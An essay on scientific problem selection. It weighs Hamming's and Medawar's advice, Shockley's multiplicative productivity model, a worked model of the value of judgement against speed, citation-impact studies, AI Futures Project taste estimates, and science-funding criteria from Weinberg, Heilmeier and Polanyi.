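# Choosing research problems: importance, tractability and the case for selection over speed

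## What problem selection is and who says it matters most

Problem selection is deciding which research problem to work on. It comes before the experiments, proofs and programming that take up most of a scientist's time, and universities teach it far less than they teach that work. The epidemiologists Vandenbroucke and Pearce (2018) wrote in *From ideas to studies* that most courses and textbooks in their field assume the student already has a question. Yet some eminent scientists have held that the choice of problem matters more than what follows, including technical skill and long hours. Older researchers mostly pass this claim on as advice to younger ones, and its most famous version is a talk the mathematician Richard Hamming gave in 1986.

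A *research problem* is a question or goal that a researcher could adopt and spend months or years on. For example, the molecular biologist Max Perutz recalled in the London Review of Books' *true science* that he took 22 years to solve the structure of haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood. The physicist Steven Weinberg pointed out, in advice to young scientists that appears in the *FGLS reading package*, that professors give students only problems they know to be solvable, and that it makes no difference whether those problems matter to science. Research problems differ from these exercises because they may not be solvable and their importance to science does matter.

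*Problem selection* is deciding which problem to work on, as Perutz did when he chose haemoglobin over other molecules. *Execution* is everything a researcher does to solve the problem after choosing it. For Perutz, that meant growing crystals, photographing them with X-rays and working out from the photographs where the atoms lay.

*Importance* is how much the world would gain, in knowledge or practical benefit, from solving the problem. Developing a cheap, fully effective malaria vaccine would be very important, while slightly improving an estimate that nobody uses would have almost no importance. *Tractability* is how likely a given amount of work is to solve the problem with current tools. Sequencing a patient's whole genome was not feasible in 1960 but is a routine laboratory test today. *Research taste* is the largely tacit judgement of which problems and experiments are worth pursuing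 before their results are known. A supervisor who backs one of two proposals within a minute but struggles to explain why is exercising taste, whether good or bad.

### Hamming's talk

Hamming (1986) gave the talk *You And Your Research* to about 200 staff and visitors at Bell Communications Research (Bellcore) on 7 March 1986. He had spent 30 years at Bell Laboratories, the telephone company's research arm, where he shared an office for a while with Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. Before that, he had run the computing machines at Los Alamos for the physicists building the atomic bomb, and he told his audience that he had envied those physicists. He wanted to know how people who did great work, the kind that wins Nobel Prizes, differed from those who might have done it.

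Part of Hamming's answer came from lunches at Bell Labs, where he moved from the physicists' table to the chemists'. He first asked the chemists what the important problems in their field were, and about a week later he asked which important problems they were working on. Later still, he asked why they were at Bell Labs if their work was not important and not likely to lead to anything important. After that he was no longer welcome at the table. In the autumn, one of the chemists, Dave McCall, told him that the remark had bothered him and that he had thought about it all summer. McCall became head of his department a couple of months later and eventually joined the National Academy of Engineering. Hamming said he had never heard the others at the table mentioned in scientific circles.

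McCall also told Hamming that he had not changed his research, which makes the story less clearly a lesson about choosing problems. His summer of thinking may have helped him choose better problems later, but Hamming did not say whether it did.

Hamming called a problem important only if someone had an *attack* on it, his word for a concrete line of approach with a reasonable chance of working. "It's not the consequence that makes a problem important," he said. Nobody at Bell Labs in his time worked on time travel, teleportation or antigravity, though success at any of them would have guaranteed a Nobel Prize and as much money as anyone could ask for. He did not consider these problems important, because nobody had an attack on them.

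This definition builds tractability into importance, and it gets Hamming into trouble within the same talk. Great scientists, he went on to say, carry around between 10 and 20 important problems for which they are still looking for an attack. On his own definition there can be no such problems. The definition also makes his central warning, that someone who does not work on an important problem is unlikely to do important work, close to true by the meaning of the words, since "important" already means both valuable and within reach. (He called the warning perfectly obvious.)

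From here on, "importance" does not imply that anyone knows how to begin on a problem. Antigravity is enormously important but, at present, hopeless. The 10 to 20 problems on the great scientist's list are important but not yet tractable, and the scientist is watching for that to change. Using one word for both importance and tractability hides the difference between two ways to waste a career. A scientist can solve problems that nobody needed solved, or spend decades on one that everybody needs solved but is out of reach. Hamming thought the first was what usually happened. As far as he could tell, average scientists spend almost all their time on problems that they themselves believe are unimportant and will lead nowhere important.

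When a new idea or technique turns up, a person who keeps a list of waiting problems recognises at once which one it bears on, and drops everything else to pursue it. Hamming illustrated the danger of being slow with a story he said he could not vouch for. A friend from Los Alamos had told him that before European researchers discovered nuclear fission, physicists at Berkeley already had data that would have revealed it, but had not got round to analysing them because they were busy building more equipment.

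Most of Hamming's advice concerned habits that keep a person in touch with what matters. From Friday lunch onwards he would discuss only "great thoughts", which he estimated took up 10% of his working time. He asked how computers would change science and the telephone company AT&T. At the time, nine experiments in ten took place in the laboratory and one on a computer. He told the vice presidents that the proportion would reverse, and they dismissed this as the view of a mathematician with no sense of reality. For the same reason, he advised reading more to find out what the problems are than to find out how other people solved them.

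Hamming also observed that colleagues who worked with their office doors closed got more done in the short term, but ten years later did not quite know which problems were worth working on. Those who kept their doors open were interrupted more, but they picked up clues about what might be important. He called the correlation "pretty good" but gave no counts to support it, and he admitted that he could not prove cause and effect, since a closed door might simply go with a closed mind.

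In his account, selection continued after the work began. He once had to use an early digital computer to solve a problem that the best analog machines could not handle, and he was getting the answer by a crude method. Then he saw that the real task was to show that a digital machine could beat analog machines at the kind of problem they were built for. He reworked the method into an elegant theory, got the same numbers, and had a technique that carried his name for years. He said that changing the problem slightly had let him do important work instead of trivial work.

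In the same talk, Hamming also warned against aiming too high. He had watched Walter Brattain, who shared the Nobel Prize for the transistor, become unable to work on anything but great problems, and he believed that fame had ruined Shannon in the same way. He said such people stop working on the small problems that grow into important ones. Hamming also thought success depended on more than the choice of problem. He spoke at length about courage, emotional commitment and an extra hour of thinking each day, whose benefits he compared to compound interest.

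### The art of the soluble

Two decades earlier, the British immunologist Peter Medawar had stressed tractability. The writer Arthur Koestler had published *The Act of Creation*, a book on creativity in the arts and sciences, and had complained that scientists do not seem to tackle the big, hard questions. Medawar replied in his review of the book, published in the *New Statesman* on 19 June 1964, according to Today in Science History's *Sir Peter B. Medawar Quotes on Mind*. If politics is the art of the possible, he wrote, "research is surely the art of the soluble". He later included the review in his collection *The Art of the Soluble* (1967).

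People often quote Medawar's phrase "the art of the soluble" alone, which makes it sound like a defence of playing safe. *Proper Studies and the Art of the Soluble* (Taylor, 2008) quotes more of the passage, which makes a stronger demand: "Good scientists study the most important problems they think they can solve." Medawar added that scientists' profession is to solve problems, not merely to grapple with them, and that this is why some of the most important problems in biology were not yet on the agenda of practical research. He was willing to call a problem important while conceding that nobody could yet solve it, so he separated importance from tractability, which Hamming would later merge.

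Medawar's sentence amounts to a two-step rule in which a researcher first excludes the problems they cannot solve, then chooses the most important of the rest. The rule works well if every problem is either soluble or insoluble, but it doesn't help someone choose between a modest result that is almost certain and a great one with a one-in-ten chance, because tractability comes in degrees.

Whether a problem is soluble also depends on who is asking. Vandenbroucke and Pearce read the phrase as advice to limit a question to what one can solve with the resources at hand, and they added that this does not justify preferring trivial questions with easy answers. Sociologists of science use a related term, the "do-able problem", which they take from Joan Fujimura. In *From ‘making lists’ to conducting ‘well-rounded’ studies*, an article on soil microbial ecology, do-ability depends partly on the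 materials, people and time that a group has or can get, and partly on forecasts of how risky the project looks, whether it will yield publications soon enough and what a career in the field requires. Do-ability is broader than tractability, since a solvable problem may still not be do-able for a young researcher whose contract ends in two years.

Medawar was as severe as Hamming about importance. Today in Science History's *Sir Peter B. Medawar Quotes on Scientist* quotes him as saying that "dull or piffling problems yield dull or piffling answers." He added that an interesting problem is not enough, because the answer has to matter to science or to mankind. His example was James Watson, who worked out the structure of DNA with Francis Crick. Medawar estimated that Oxford and Cambridge produced more than twenty graduates of similar ability in the 1950s, but Watson had the advantage that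 "he had something important to be clever about".

### The weight of the testimony

In machine learning, John Schulman, who developed several widely used methods for training systems by trial and error, makes the claim most directly. In *An Opinionated Guide to ML Research*, Schulman (2020) told newcomers that the ability to choose the right problems is even more important than raw technical skill. He wrote the guide in 2017 for a training programme at OpenAI. He thought that exceptionally smart and hard-working people who fail to do great research fail mainly because they work on unimportant problems. He also thought that researchers develop taste over time by watching which ideas lead to others and which are forgotten.

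An immunologist, a mathematician and a machine-learning researcher thus agree, though not entirely independently. Schulman opens his essay by recommending Hamming's talk and says the essay covers similar ground, so his view partly comes from Hamming's.

The larger difficulty is that the evidence comes mostly from people who succeeded. Hamming himself used the words "biased sample", though about a narrower matter. He had asked people who did great work whether the struggle was worth it, but had never dared to ask those who did not. Biographies and conversations with great scientists have the same bias. They show, at best, what share of successful people had chosen important problems. Someone choosing a problem needs to know what share of the people who chose important problems succeeded, which means also counting those who failed, and they rarely give talks. Hindsight adds to the bias, because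 a problem solved with spectacular results looks afterwards as though it had always been important.

Hamming's evidence was better than a list of successful scientists because he compared colleagues in one laboratory, with similar facilities. He thought quite a few of the mathematicians there were far abler than he was, yet produced less. The comparison therefore partly controls for talent and surroundings. But he alone judged who was able and which problems were important, and he judged the success of people at the chemistry table by whether he had heard of them since.

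The Spanish neuroanatomist Santiago Ramón y Cajal gave different advice. In an extract published by The MIT Press Reader as *The Most Important Scientific Problems Have Yet to Be Solved*, he encouraged beginners to gather the details that greater discoverers had missed. He argued that searching for minutiae sharpens people's observation enough that they can solve important problems. If he was right, scientists who work only on important problems from the start would miss the training that makes those problems tractable.

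In *What is the question?*, Yanai and Lercher (2019) argued that scientists mostly create their questions, often while lost in the middle of another project, rather than choose them from a list. As evidence, they compared five top open problems in the life sciences, posed in 1997, with a 2015 list of the five biggest biological discoveries of the previous 25 years, and found very little overlap. The comparison is weak, partly because the 2015 list came from a company blog and one of its entries, the cloning of Dolly the sheep, dates from 1996, before the questions were posed. Another entry, RNA interference, is a mechanism of gene regulation, which was on the 1997 list. The 1997 list also included predicting a protein's shape from its sequence, a problem that DeepMind's program AlphaFold largely solved in 2020.

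Their account of how questions change is more convincing. Nobody knew how to start answering "Why do bacteria have CRISPR elements?", a question about a strange repeating pattern in bacterial DNA. Francisco Mojica asked what one could learn from the resemblance between the stretches separating the repeats and known DNA sequences. The stretches turned out to be copies of viral DNA, which guide a bacterial immune system to its targets. Mojica had found a tractable version of the original question, much as Hamming did with his differential equations. So problem selection has to include framing problems as well as choosing among those that other people have framed.

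Testimony of this kind is a reason to take the claim seriously, but it gives little idea of how much a better choice of problem can add, compared with working faster or more skilfully. It is also unclear whether anyone can judge a problem's importance before it is solved, or tell a problem that is ready for attack from one that will take a decade. Researchers need a way to choose when the most important problem is also the least tractable, and a way to decide when to give up. The right choice may also depend on what others are working on. If every able scientist in a field asks Hamming's question and arrives at the same answer, that problem may no longer be the right one for the next scientist to choose.

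## Whether choosing well beats working fast

In 1957 the physicist William Shockley, who shared the Nobel Prize for the transistor, published a model of why some scientists produce so much more than others. His paper, *On the Statistics of Individual Variations of Productivity in Research Laboratories*, drew on publication and patent counts from Bell Labs and from other laboratories and universities. Most researchers produced little, and a few produced a great deal. An ecologist's blog post, *William Shockley on what makes a person who publishes a lot*, sets out his explanation. To publish a paper, a scientist has to clear eight hurdles: think of a good problem, work on it, recognise a worthwhile result, decide when to stop and write up, write adequately, make use of criticism, submit the paper, and persist with the changes the journal wants. If p₁ is the scientist's chance of clearing the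 first hurdle, p₂ the second and so on, the rate of publishing is proportional to p₁ × p₂ × … × p₈.

Multiplication turns small advantages into large ones. A scientist who is 50% better than average at each of the eight steps will publish 1.5⁸, or about 25, times as much as the average scientist. Multiplication also explains why publication counts are so lopsided. The logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, and sums of many independent quantities tend towards a bell curve. The logarithm of output therefore roughly follows a bell curve, which makes output itself roughly *log-normal*.

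Thinking of a good problem comes first on Shockley's list, but it carries no extra weight, because the factors are multiplied together and raising any one of them by 10% raises the result by 10%. The ecologist took the paper's main lesson to be that all eight abilities count about equally. Someone who is close to zero on one cannot make up for it with the others, so a scientist with wonderful ideas who never finishes a manuscript publishes nothing.

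Hamming's claim therefore requires, besides the multiplication, that researchers differ more in how well they choose problems than in how fast they work. If the best choosers pick problems worth ten times the typical one, while the fastest workers finish in a third of the typical time, then choice explains more of the difference between great and ordinary careers. If the figures were reversed, speed would explain more. An individual gains most from improving whichever has more room for improvement. *Leaky Pipelines*, an essay on processes of this kind, points out that once someone has improved several stages, the neglected stage becomes a severe bottleneck. A quick and skilful experimenter who works on dull questions therefore gains most from choosing better, while a slow worker with an excellent list of questions gains most from speeding up.

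Shockley's data cannot show which factor varies more. He counted papers, so a trivial paper counted as much as a great discovery, and a "good problem" was in effect one that led to a publishable paper. The shape of the distribution does not show which abilities produced it either. Zener (1968), in *An Analysis of Scientific Productivity*, refitted Shockley's figures, assuming each factor is spread evenly between zero and some maximum. At Los Alamos, 161 men had published 258 papers in four years, and more than a third had published none. Three factors were enough to reproduce the curve. This pleased Zener, who had told students for years that research demands curiosity, ability to learn and intellectual vigour. His list does not include choosing a good problem, and the fit does not show whether it should.

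Readers of the ecologist's post also objected that early success brings money and students, which bring more success. This feedback, which sociologists call the Matthew effect, could produce a lopsided distribution even among people of equal ability. They added that researchers collaborate, so someone who chooses problems badly but works superbly can team up with someone who has the opposite strengths.

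### How much a better choice adds

How much a researcher gains by choosing well depends on how widely problems differ in value. Suppose that the value of a year's work, allowing for the chance that it fails, follows a log-normal distribution across the problems a researcher could take up. The standard deviation of its natural logarithm then measures how widely the problems differ. If that standard deviation is 1.5, a problem one standard deviation above the median is worth about 4.5 times as much as the median problem.

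The researcher cannot see V and has only a rating of each problem. Let r be the correlation between the ratings and log V, so that r = 0 means the ratings are worthless and r = 1 means they are perfect. If the ratings also follow a bell curve, then the expected value of a problem rated j standard deviations above average is

E[V | j] = exp(m + r·s·j + s²(1 − r²)/2),

where m is the average of log V. Moving up one standard deviation in the ratings changes j to j + 1. The other terms cancel, and the expected value rises by a factor of exp(r·s).

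| Spread of problem value (s) | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 2.1 | 2.9 |
| 2.0 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 2.7 | 4.1 |

Working twice as fast doubles the value a researcher produces, if the extra work is as good as the rest. With s = 1.5, picking a problem rated one standard deviation higher multiplies expected value by 1.6 for a judge with r = 0.3 and by 2.9 for one with r = 0.7. At that spread, picking the higher-rated problem beats doubling speed only if the correlation r is above about 0.46.

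So Hamming's claim depends on two conditions. Problems have to differ greatly in value, and researchers have to be able to tell which are valuable before doing the work. People who defend the claim usually argue for the first condition by comparing great discoveries with forgettable papers, but a wide spread doesn't help researchers who can't see it. Nobody has measured s for research problems, and 1.5 is only an illustration. Evidence about r is also thin. Anthropic estimates that its researchers agree with the human labels on a set of paired research proposals 77% of the time, but this measures agreement with other people's opinions, not with how the research turned out.

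Even with good judgement, results depend a lot on chance. If ratings correlate with actual value at r = 0.3 and two problems are rated one standard deviation apart, the higher-rated one will turn out to be worth less 41% of the time. At r = 0.7, that still happens 24% of the time. A scientist who chooses perhaps a dozen major problems in a lifetime may therefore choose well and still achieve little.

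If s = 1.5, a researcher who lists ten problems and picks the highest-rated one, rather than one at random, multiplies expected value by about 1.9 when r = 0.3 and by about 3.6 when r = 0.7. Even weak judgement therefore helps nearly as much as doubling one's speed, provided the researcher has several problems to choose from. Extending the list to twenty raises the multiplier for r = 0.3 only from 1.9 to 2.2, so the first few alternatives matter most. On this arithmetic, the list of 10 to 20 problems that Hamming attributed to great scientists looks sensible even for someone with mediocre taste.

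The limit on working hours also favours choosing well. Someone who already works 50 hours a week cannot work 150, but the difference in value between two problems has no such limit. Choosing also takes little time compared with the years of work to which it commits a researcher. A month spent comparing options before a three-year project takes up about 3% of the time, so it is worthwhile if it raises the project's expected value by a little over 3%. Hamming's Friday afternoons took 10% of his working time, so to break even he needed problems worth about 11% more than those he would otherwise have worked on. In the example with ten candidates and s = 1.5, raising r from 0.30 to 0.36 would have been enough.

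### The case for speed

Hamming himself made one of the best-known arguments on the other side, for hard work. A few years after joining Bell Labs, he discovered that the mathematician John Tukey, who seemed to know vastly more than he did, was slightly younger. He asked his department head, Bode, how that was possible. Bode replied that Hamming would be surprised how much he would know if he had worked as hard as Tukey for that many years. Hamming concluded that knowledge and productivity grow like compound interest, and that if one of two equally able people works 10% more than the other, the harder worker will produce more than twice as much.

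The claim of "more than twice" is hard to defend. Suppose that each hour of work raises a researcher's productivity by a fixed percentage. For 10% more work to double lifetime output, the productivity of the person who works less would have to grow about a thousandfold over a career. If it grows tenfold, the extra 10% of work yields about 29% more output. That is much more than 10%, and a good reason to work hard when young, but it is smaller than most of the gains from choice in the table.

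How fast knowledge compounds also depends on what a person works on. Early in his work with computers, Hamming solved one problem after another for other people, and one Friday he went home depressed at the prospect of doing so for the rest of his life. He resolved never again to solve an isolated problem except as a representative of a class, so that each solution would prepare him for the following year's problems. This choice made his later work faster. Many of his good friends at Bell Labs had worked as hard as he had, or harder, and had less to show for it. He blamed misapplied effort.

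Another argument for speed is that fast workers get more attempts. If r is low, researchers can't reliably tell which problem will pay off, so it makes sense to try many. The value of the extra attempts depends on how one measures a career. If every result counts, a researcher who finishes twenty projects instead of ten produces twice as much. If only the best result counts, as it does for anyone hoping for a Nobel Prize, doubling the number of attempts helps less, because the extra ten matter only if one of them beats the first ten. With s = 1.5, the best of twenty projects is typically worth about 1.6 times the best of ten. A researcher with weak judgement (r = 0.3) who cares only about the best result would gain about as much by choosing each problem one standard deviation better.

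Fast work also brings quicker feedback, which may be the strongest argument for it because feedback can improve choice. Schulman thought that researchers acquire taste by watching which ideas prove fruitful. If so, someone who finishes a project every six months gets six results to learn from in three years, while a colleague with a three-year project gets one, and r rises faster for the first researcher. The essay *You can't skip exploration* warns against conflating knowledge with learning, or learning with exploring, and people make a similar mistake when they treat taste as a fixed talent. Much of taste comes from running experiments and seeing the results, and it goes out of date as the field moves on to different experiments.

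Working quickly should improve a researcher's sense of what is tractable much sooner than their sense of what is important. They learn within days or weeks whether an experiment worked, but may not learn for a decade whether the result mattered. Someone who relies on fast feedback alone could become very good at finding problems they can solve while remaining poor at judging which ones are worth solving.

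Speeding up one part of research speeds up the whole by less than one might expect. In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) divided AI research into implementing experiments and selecting them, which includes interpreting their results. They guessed that AI systems able to make coding about 100 times faster would make progress in AI software only about five times faster, because researchers would still have to wait for experiments to run, discuss the results and decide what to try next. Likewise, a scientist who spends half of each project writing code would finish projects only twice as fast if she learned to write it instantly. Picking a problem worth three times as much would triple the value of the project, regardless of how she divides her time.

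Speed can also tempt people into less valuable work. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, distinguished gains in speed from gains in value in a survey of how people use AI at work. In its example, a researcher uses AI to build an interactive dashboard for their data. The work goes much faster than it would without AI, but the dashboard may matter little to the project. Respondents reported a median increase of 1.4 to 2 times in the value of their work. METR expects that people asked about speed would usually give higher figures. It also suspects that many respondents think in terms of speed even when asked about value, which makes the reported gains in value doubtful.

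### What scientists' careers can show

Publication records offer a way to test some of this, since they contain thousands of careers, including unsuccessful ones. Roberta Sinatra and colleagues (2016), in *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact*, tried to separate the part of a scientist's success that belongs to the person from the part that is luck. They modelled the citations c that a paper receives in its first ten years as a product of two numbers,

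c = Q × p.

Each scientist has a personal factor, Q, that stays the same throughout their career. The luck term, p, varies by paper, but every scientist draws it from the same distribution. A scientist with twice the Q of a colleague can expect twice the citations for a paper with the same luck.

*Author Impact* (2020), a review of ways to measure researchers, gives a formula for estimating Q that averages the logarithms of the citations to all of a scientist's papers, subtracts the average logarithm of the luck term, p, and takes the exponential of the result. Averaging over many papers is meant to cancel out the luck. The number of papers a scientist publishes, N, enters separately, and *Success and luck in creative careers* (2019) describes the full model as a joint log-normal distribution of N, Q and p. Speed enters the model through N, because a scientist who publishes more draws more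 often from the distribution of luck and has a better chance of at least one very large draw.

The best-known finding, from Sinatra and colleagues, is that a scientist's most cited paper is equally likely to be anywhere in the sequence of their papers. Highly cited papers do tend to come early in a career, but they attributed this to scientists publishing more in those years. They also found that Q, their estimate of a scientist's ability to turn ideas into highly cited papers, stayed stable over a career and helped to predict the impact of later work.

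The timing result supports the argument from attempts, since each paper seems to have about the same chance of being a scientist's best. It also seems to conflict with the view that taste matters a great deal and grows with experience. If scientists became much better at choosing problems, and their choices largely determined their impact, their most cited papers should come disproportionately late in the sequence of their publications. That view could still be right if declining energy or technical skill cancels out improving taste, or if taste improves mostly before the first publications. Citations are also a crude measure of a discovery's worth.

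The stable personal factor, Q, cannot separate skill at choosing problems from skill at executing them, because citations reflect the product of the two. Imagine one scientist who picks problems three times as promising as average and executes them with average skill, and another who picks average problems and executes them three times as well. Both write papers with three times the usual citations, so they have the same Q. Q also includes anything else that raises the citations to all of a person's papers, such as a famous name, a rich laboratory or a field in which people cite one another freely, so it does not prove that ability matters.

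Later work has questioned whether Q is constant and whether it measures ability at all. *Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers* (2017) modified the model to let a scientist's typical impact rise for a limited period, and it treats that rise as a temporary improvement in skill. But the same pattern would appear if a scientist's skill stayed constant and they found an unusually rich problem, then spent several years publishing on it.

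*Stochastic modeling of scientific impact* (2021) offers a more radical alternative, which explains success without differences in talent. It starts from a study of misprints in reference lists, which suggested that scientists copy about 80% of their citations from the reference lists of other papers. In a simple model of this behaviour, papers become famous mainly because people have already cited them. The simple model did not fit the findings of Sinatra and colleagues, but an upgraded version could reproduce the pattern that had led them to introduce Q. If two such different models fit the same records, the fit of either is weak evidence about what makes a scientist successful.

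### How much taste varies among AI researchers

The AI Futures Project, which forecasts the development of AI, has estimated how much better the best human researchers' taste is than their colleagues'. It needed the estimate because its forecasts depend on how much faster AI research would go if AI systems had taste that good. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) treats taste as a multiplier on the value a researcher gets from each experiment. Research effort is then taste multiplied by the rate at which a company can run experiments, which is Shockley's product with two factors instead of eight.

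The forecasters set the taste of the median researcher at a leading AI company to 1, assumed that taste follows a log-normal distribution, and estimated the taste of a researcher at the 99.9th percentile. Eli Lifland's median estimate was 3.7, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that he has raised it to 4. Daniel Kokotajlo's estimate is also about 4, and their colleague Brendan's is 4.35. A figure of 4 means that the best researcher in a thousand gets four times as much out of the same experiments as the median researcher.

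On that estimate, each standard deviation of taste multiplies the value of an experiment by about 1.6. A researcher would need better taste than roughly 94% of the field to match a typical colleague who runs experiments twice as fast. This moderately supports the claim that taste matters more than speed. The best researchers have a large advantage, but most researchers could gain more by doubling their rate of experiments than by improving their taste by one standard deviation. They may have no way to double that rate, however, when computing power limits experiments, as it often does in AI.

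The numbers are based mainly on judgement. The AI Futures Project says that only some of the values in its model are supported by data and the rest are intuitive guesses. Twelve survey responses gave some support to the assumption that taste grows by a constant factor with each standard deviation, but the group advised treating them with great caution. A forthcoming evaluation of research taste by P-Zero Research influenced both Lifland's increase from 3.7 to 4 and Brendan's figure. Agreement among the three is therefore weaker evidence than three independent measurements would be.

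Their definition of taste is also wider than problem selection, covering setting research directions, choosing individual experiments and learning from the results. Someone could reach a multiplier of 4 by choosing the same broad problem as everyone else, then designing better experiments and learning more from the results. Choosing the problem could therefore account for most of the advantage or a small part of it.

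Pay differs far more than these estimates of taste do. Epoch AI's *Economics of superstar AI researchers* puts annual pay at around $50,000 for postdoctoral researchers and over $30 million for a few stars. The explanation it calls naive is that the stars are simply vastly better, perhaps because of their taste in designing algorithms and experiments. In Shockley's day the best researchers earned perhaps 50% to 100% more than the average, which he considered far too little for how much more they produced. But a pay gap of several hundredfold does not imply an equally large gap in taste, because if a researcher directs experiments that cost a billion dollars, choosing them just 5% better is worth about $50 million to the company.

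## Judging how important a problem is

Choosing problems carefully helps only if a researcher can predict how valuable they are, and much of a problem's value is its importance. People who call a problem important may mean that solving it would help someone directly, that it would unlock many other problems, that the answer would apply very widely, or that knowing the answer would change what someone does. A problem can be very important in one of these senses but not in another.

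The genetic code is an example. In the early 1960s biologists were working out which triple of bases, the chemical letters of DNA and RNA, specifies which amino acid in a protein. The *direct benefit* was close to nil, since knowing that three uracils in a row stand for phenylalanine didn't help any patient get better. But knowing the code *unlocked* a great deal. Biologists could read a gene as the recipe for a protein, predict what a mutation would do, and eventually get bacteria to make human insulin. The code also had great *generality*, because nearly all living things use the same one, so an answer found in bacteria held for people too. As for *whether anyone would act differently*, biochemists would have changed their planned experiments at once, though doctors in 1966 would have treated patients just as before.

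For practical questions, one can put a number on the last of these. Suppose a health service prescribes drug A, and a trial has a 20% chance of showing that drug B is enough better that switching would be worth £50 million. If doctors would switch, the trial is worth £10 million on average, before subtracting its cost. It is worth nothing to patients if habit or price would keep doctors prescribing drug A whatever the result. In basic research, the people who act differently are mostly other researchers, so this test is nearly the same as asking what further research the answer would make possible.

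The four criteria also overlap, so scoring them separately and adding up the scores risks double counting. For example, much of the value of the research that the genetic code made possible comes from later direct benefits such as insulin. Someone who gives points for enabling other research and again for eventual medical use counts the insulin twice.

### Criteria for funding science

Most published criteria come from people who advised governments, which have to compare a far wider range of problems than one scientist does. The best known are by Alvin Weinberg, a physicist who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory (not the Steven Weinberg who advised young scientists). He first published them in 1963. In *Criteria for scientific choice*, a reprint for physicists, Weinberg (1964) argued that science would eventually demand more than society could give, and that someone would then have to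 choose between, say, high-energy physics and oceanography.

The physicist Allan Bromley, who was science adviser to President George H. W. Bush, later summarised Weinberg's scheme in *What Criteria Should Be Used to Establish Funding Priorities?* (2003). The two *internal* criteria, which come from within a field, are whether the field is ready for exploitation and whether its scientists are competent, so they concern tractability and execution. The three *external* criteria concern importance, and are technological merit, social merit and scientific merit. Weinberg held that a field has most scientific merit if it "contributes most heavily to and illuminates most brightly its neighboring scientific disciplines", which is a test of how much other research it makes possible.

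Weinberg considered the external criteria more important and applied them to five fields. *Criteria for scientific choice I II*, a reader's notes on his two papers, quotes his verdicts at length.

| Field | Ready for attack? | Value to other sciences | Value to technology and society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology | Highest grade | A+ | Very high social merit, probably high medical merit |
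| High-energy physics | Yes, and with the best people | Poor | Essentially none |
| Nuclear energy | Very ripe | High in its basic aspects | Very high |
| Behavioural sciences | Unclear how to attack the important problems | Closely related to one another | Bear on every aspect of human life |
| Crewed space flight | Unclear how well people tolerate space | Remote | Remote |

His top grade for molecular biology, given partly for the cracking of the genetic code, has held up well, better than his judgement of nuclear energy. He believed that within ten or fifteen years, with a tenth of the effort going into crewed space flight, engineers could develop reactors that could draw on the uranium and thorium in the Earth's crust for millions of years. More than sixty years later, breeder reactors supply only a tiny share of the world's electricity. He may have been right about the value of such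 reactors and wrong about the timing, but he was also judging his own field as the head of a nuclear laboratory.

In *Two open letters*, Weisskopf and Weinberg (1964) agreed on the criteria but disagreed about how well high-energy physics met them. Victor Weisskopf, writing from the particle physics laboratory CERN, accepted all three external criteria and the definition of scientific merit, but he disagreed with how Weinberg applied them to his own field.

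Bromley ran into the same difficulty on a larger scale. From 1969 he chaired a survey of American physics, with Weinberg on the committee, in which about 200 physicists took part. It ranked some 69 branches of physics, though Bromley never claimed that the ranking represented a consensus. He recalled that ranking was an effective way of making enemies, but officials who had to set budgets welcomed it. He later proposed scoring research from 1 to 10 on each of six questions and adding the scores, with weights if people could agree on them. The questions cover new understanding of the universe, effects on other sciences, new technologies, contributions to security, the economy or the quality of life, returns on existing facilities, and closeness to the international frontier. Adding the scores can count the same benefit twice, and none of the questions directly covers how likely the research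 is to succeed.

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) asks for an argument instead of a score. George Heilmeier, who directed the agency from 1975 to 1977 and had done early work on liquid crystal displays, drew up eight questions that it still applies to every proposed programme. DARPA's *Heilmeier Catechism* lists them, in substance, as follows:

1. What are you trying to do, in words free of jargon?
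2. How do people do this now, and where do their methods fall short?
3. What does your approach add, and what makes you expect it to succeed?
4. Who cares, and what difference will success make?
5. What could go wrong?
6. What will the work cost?
7. When will you finish?
8. What mid-term and final "exams" will show whether it has worked?

The question "Who cares?" is about importance, but the question about current practice matters nearly as much, because a solution is worth only what it adds to what people would otherwise use. Halving the cost of making a material gains little if it already costs pennies. These questions suit an agency that can name the people who will use a result. But in 1961 the answer to "Who cares?" about the genetic code was "other biologists", and an official could have learned little from that about how much the code was worth.

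### Polanyi's case against a central judge

A year before Weinberg first published his criteria, the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi argued in *The Republic of Science* (1962) that no central authority could direct science well. He imagined a group of helpers who have to finish a giant jigsaw puzzle as fast as possible. If each helper takes a share of the pieces into a separate room, few of the pieces in any one room will fit together. The helpers do much better working in sight of one another, so that whenever one fits a piece, the others look for the next step it makes possible. A director who told everyone where to put their pieces would limit the group to what one person could see.

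Polanyi thought scientists coordinate in the same way, by reading one another's results and adjusting their own work. No scientist understands more than a tiny part of science, so the person most competent to take each step should take it. He still thought scientists could judge merit, which he divided into plausibility, originality and scientific value. Scientific value depended on accuracy, importance to the system of knowledge and the intrinsic interest of the subject. Each scientist can judge their own field and those next to it, and these overlaps maintain common standards across fields as distant as astronomy and medicine. Polanyi wanted funders to follow this shared opinion and move money towards the "growing points" of science. He rejected steering science towards public benefit, an aim he called "impossible and indeed nonsensical".

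Polanyi's main example was relativity. In January 1945 a BBC radio panel asked him and Bertrand Russell what technical uses Einstein's theory might have, and neither could think of any. The first atomic bomb exploded within months. But thousands of people were already secretly building the bomb, so two outsiders' failure to foresee it does not show that nobody could. Polanyi's stronger argument was that Einstein could not have foreseen it when he began, because a dozen or more major discoveries had yet to be made.

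Weinberg agreed that the laser's uses became apparent only after physicists had discovered the principle behind it, but he believed such cases were the exception. The two men disagreed about how often valuable uses come as a surprise, and both argued from examples without counting cases.

Polanyi also described a failed attempt at central ranking. In 1945 the body that distributed government money to British universities asked the Royal Society for lists of neglected subjects. Polanyi helped compile the list for chemistry and found the result vague and trivial. The physicist Sir Charles Darwin, who had signed the request, called the resulting reports "rather disappointing". The Royal Society eventually recommended seven new schools of research, with negligible effect as far as Polanyi could tell. He thought each university should instead appoint the most distinguished scientist it could attract,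 whatever the subject. Manchester had filled its physics chair this way four times in succession, with men who worked on spectroscopy, radioactivity, X-ray crystallography and cosmic rays, each a rare subject at the time.

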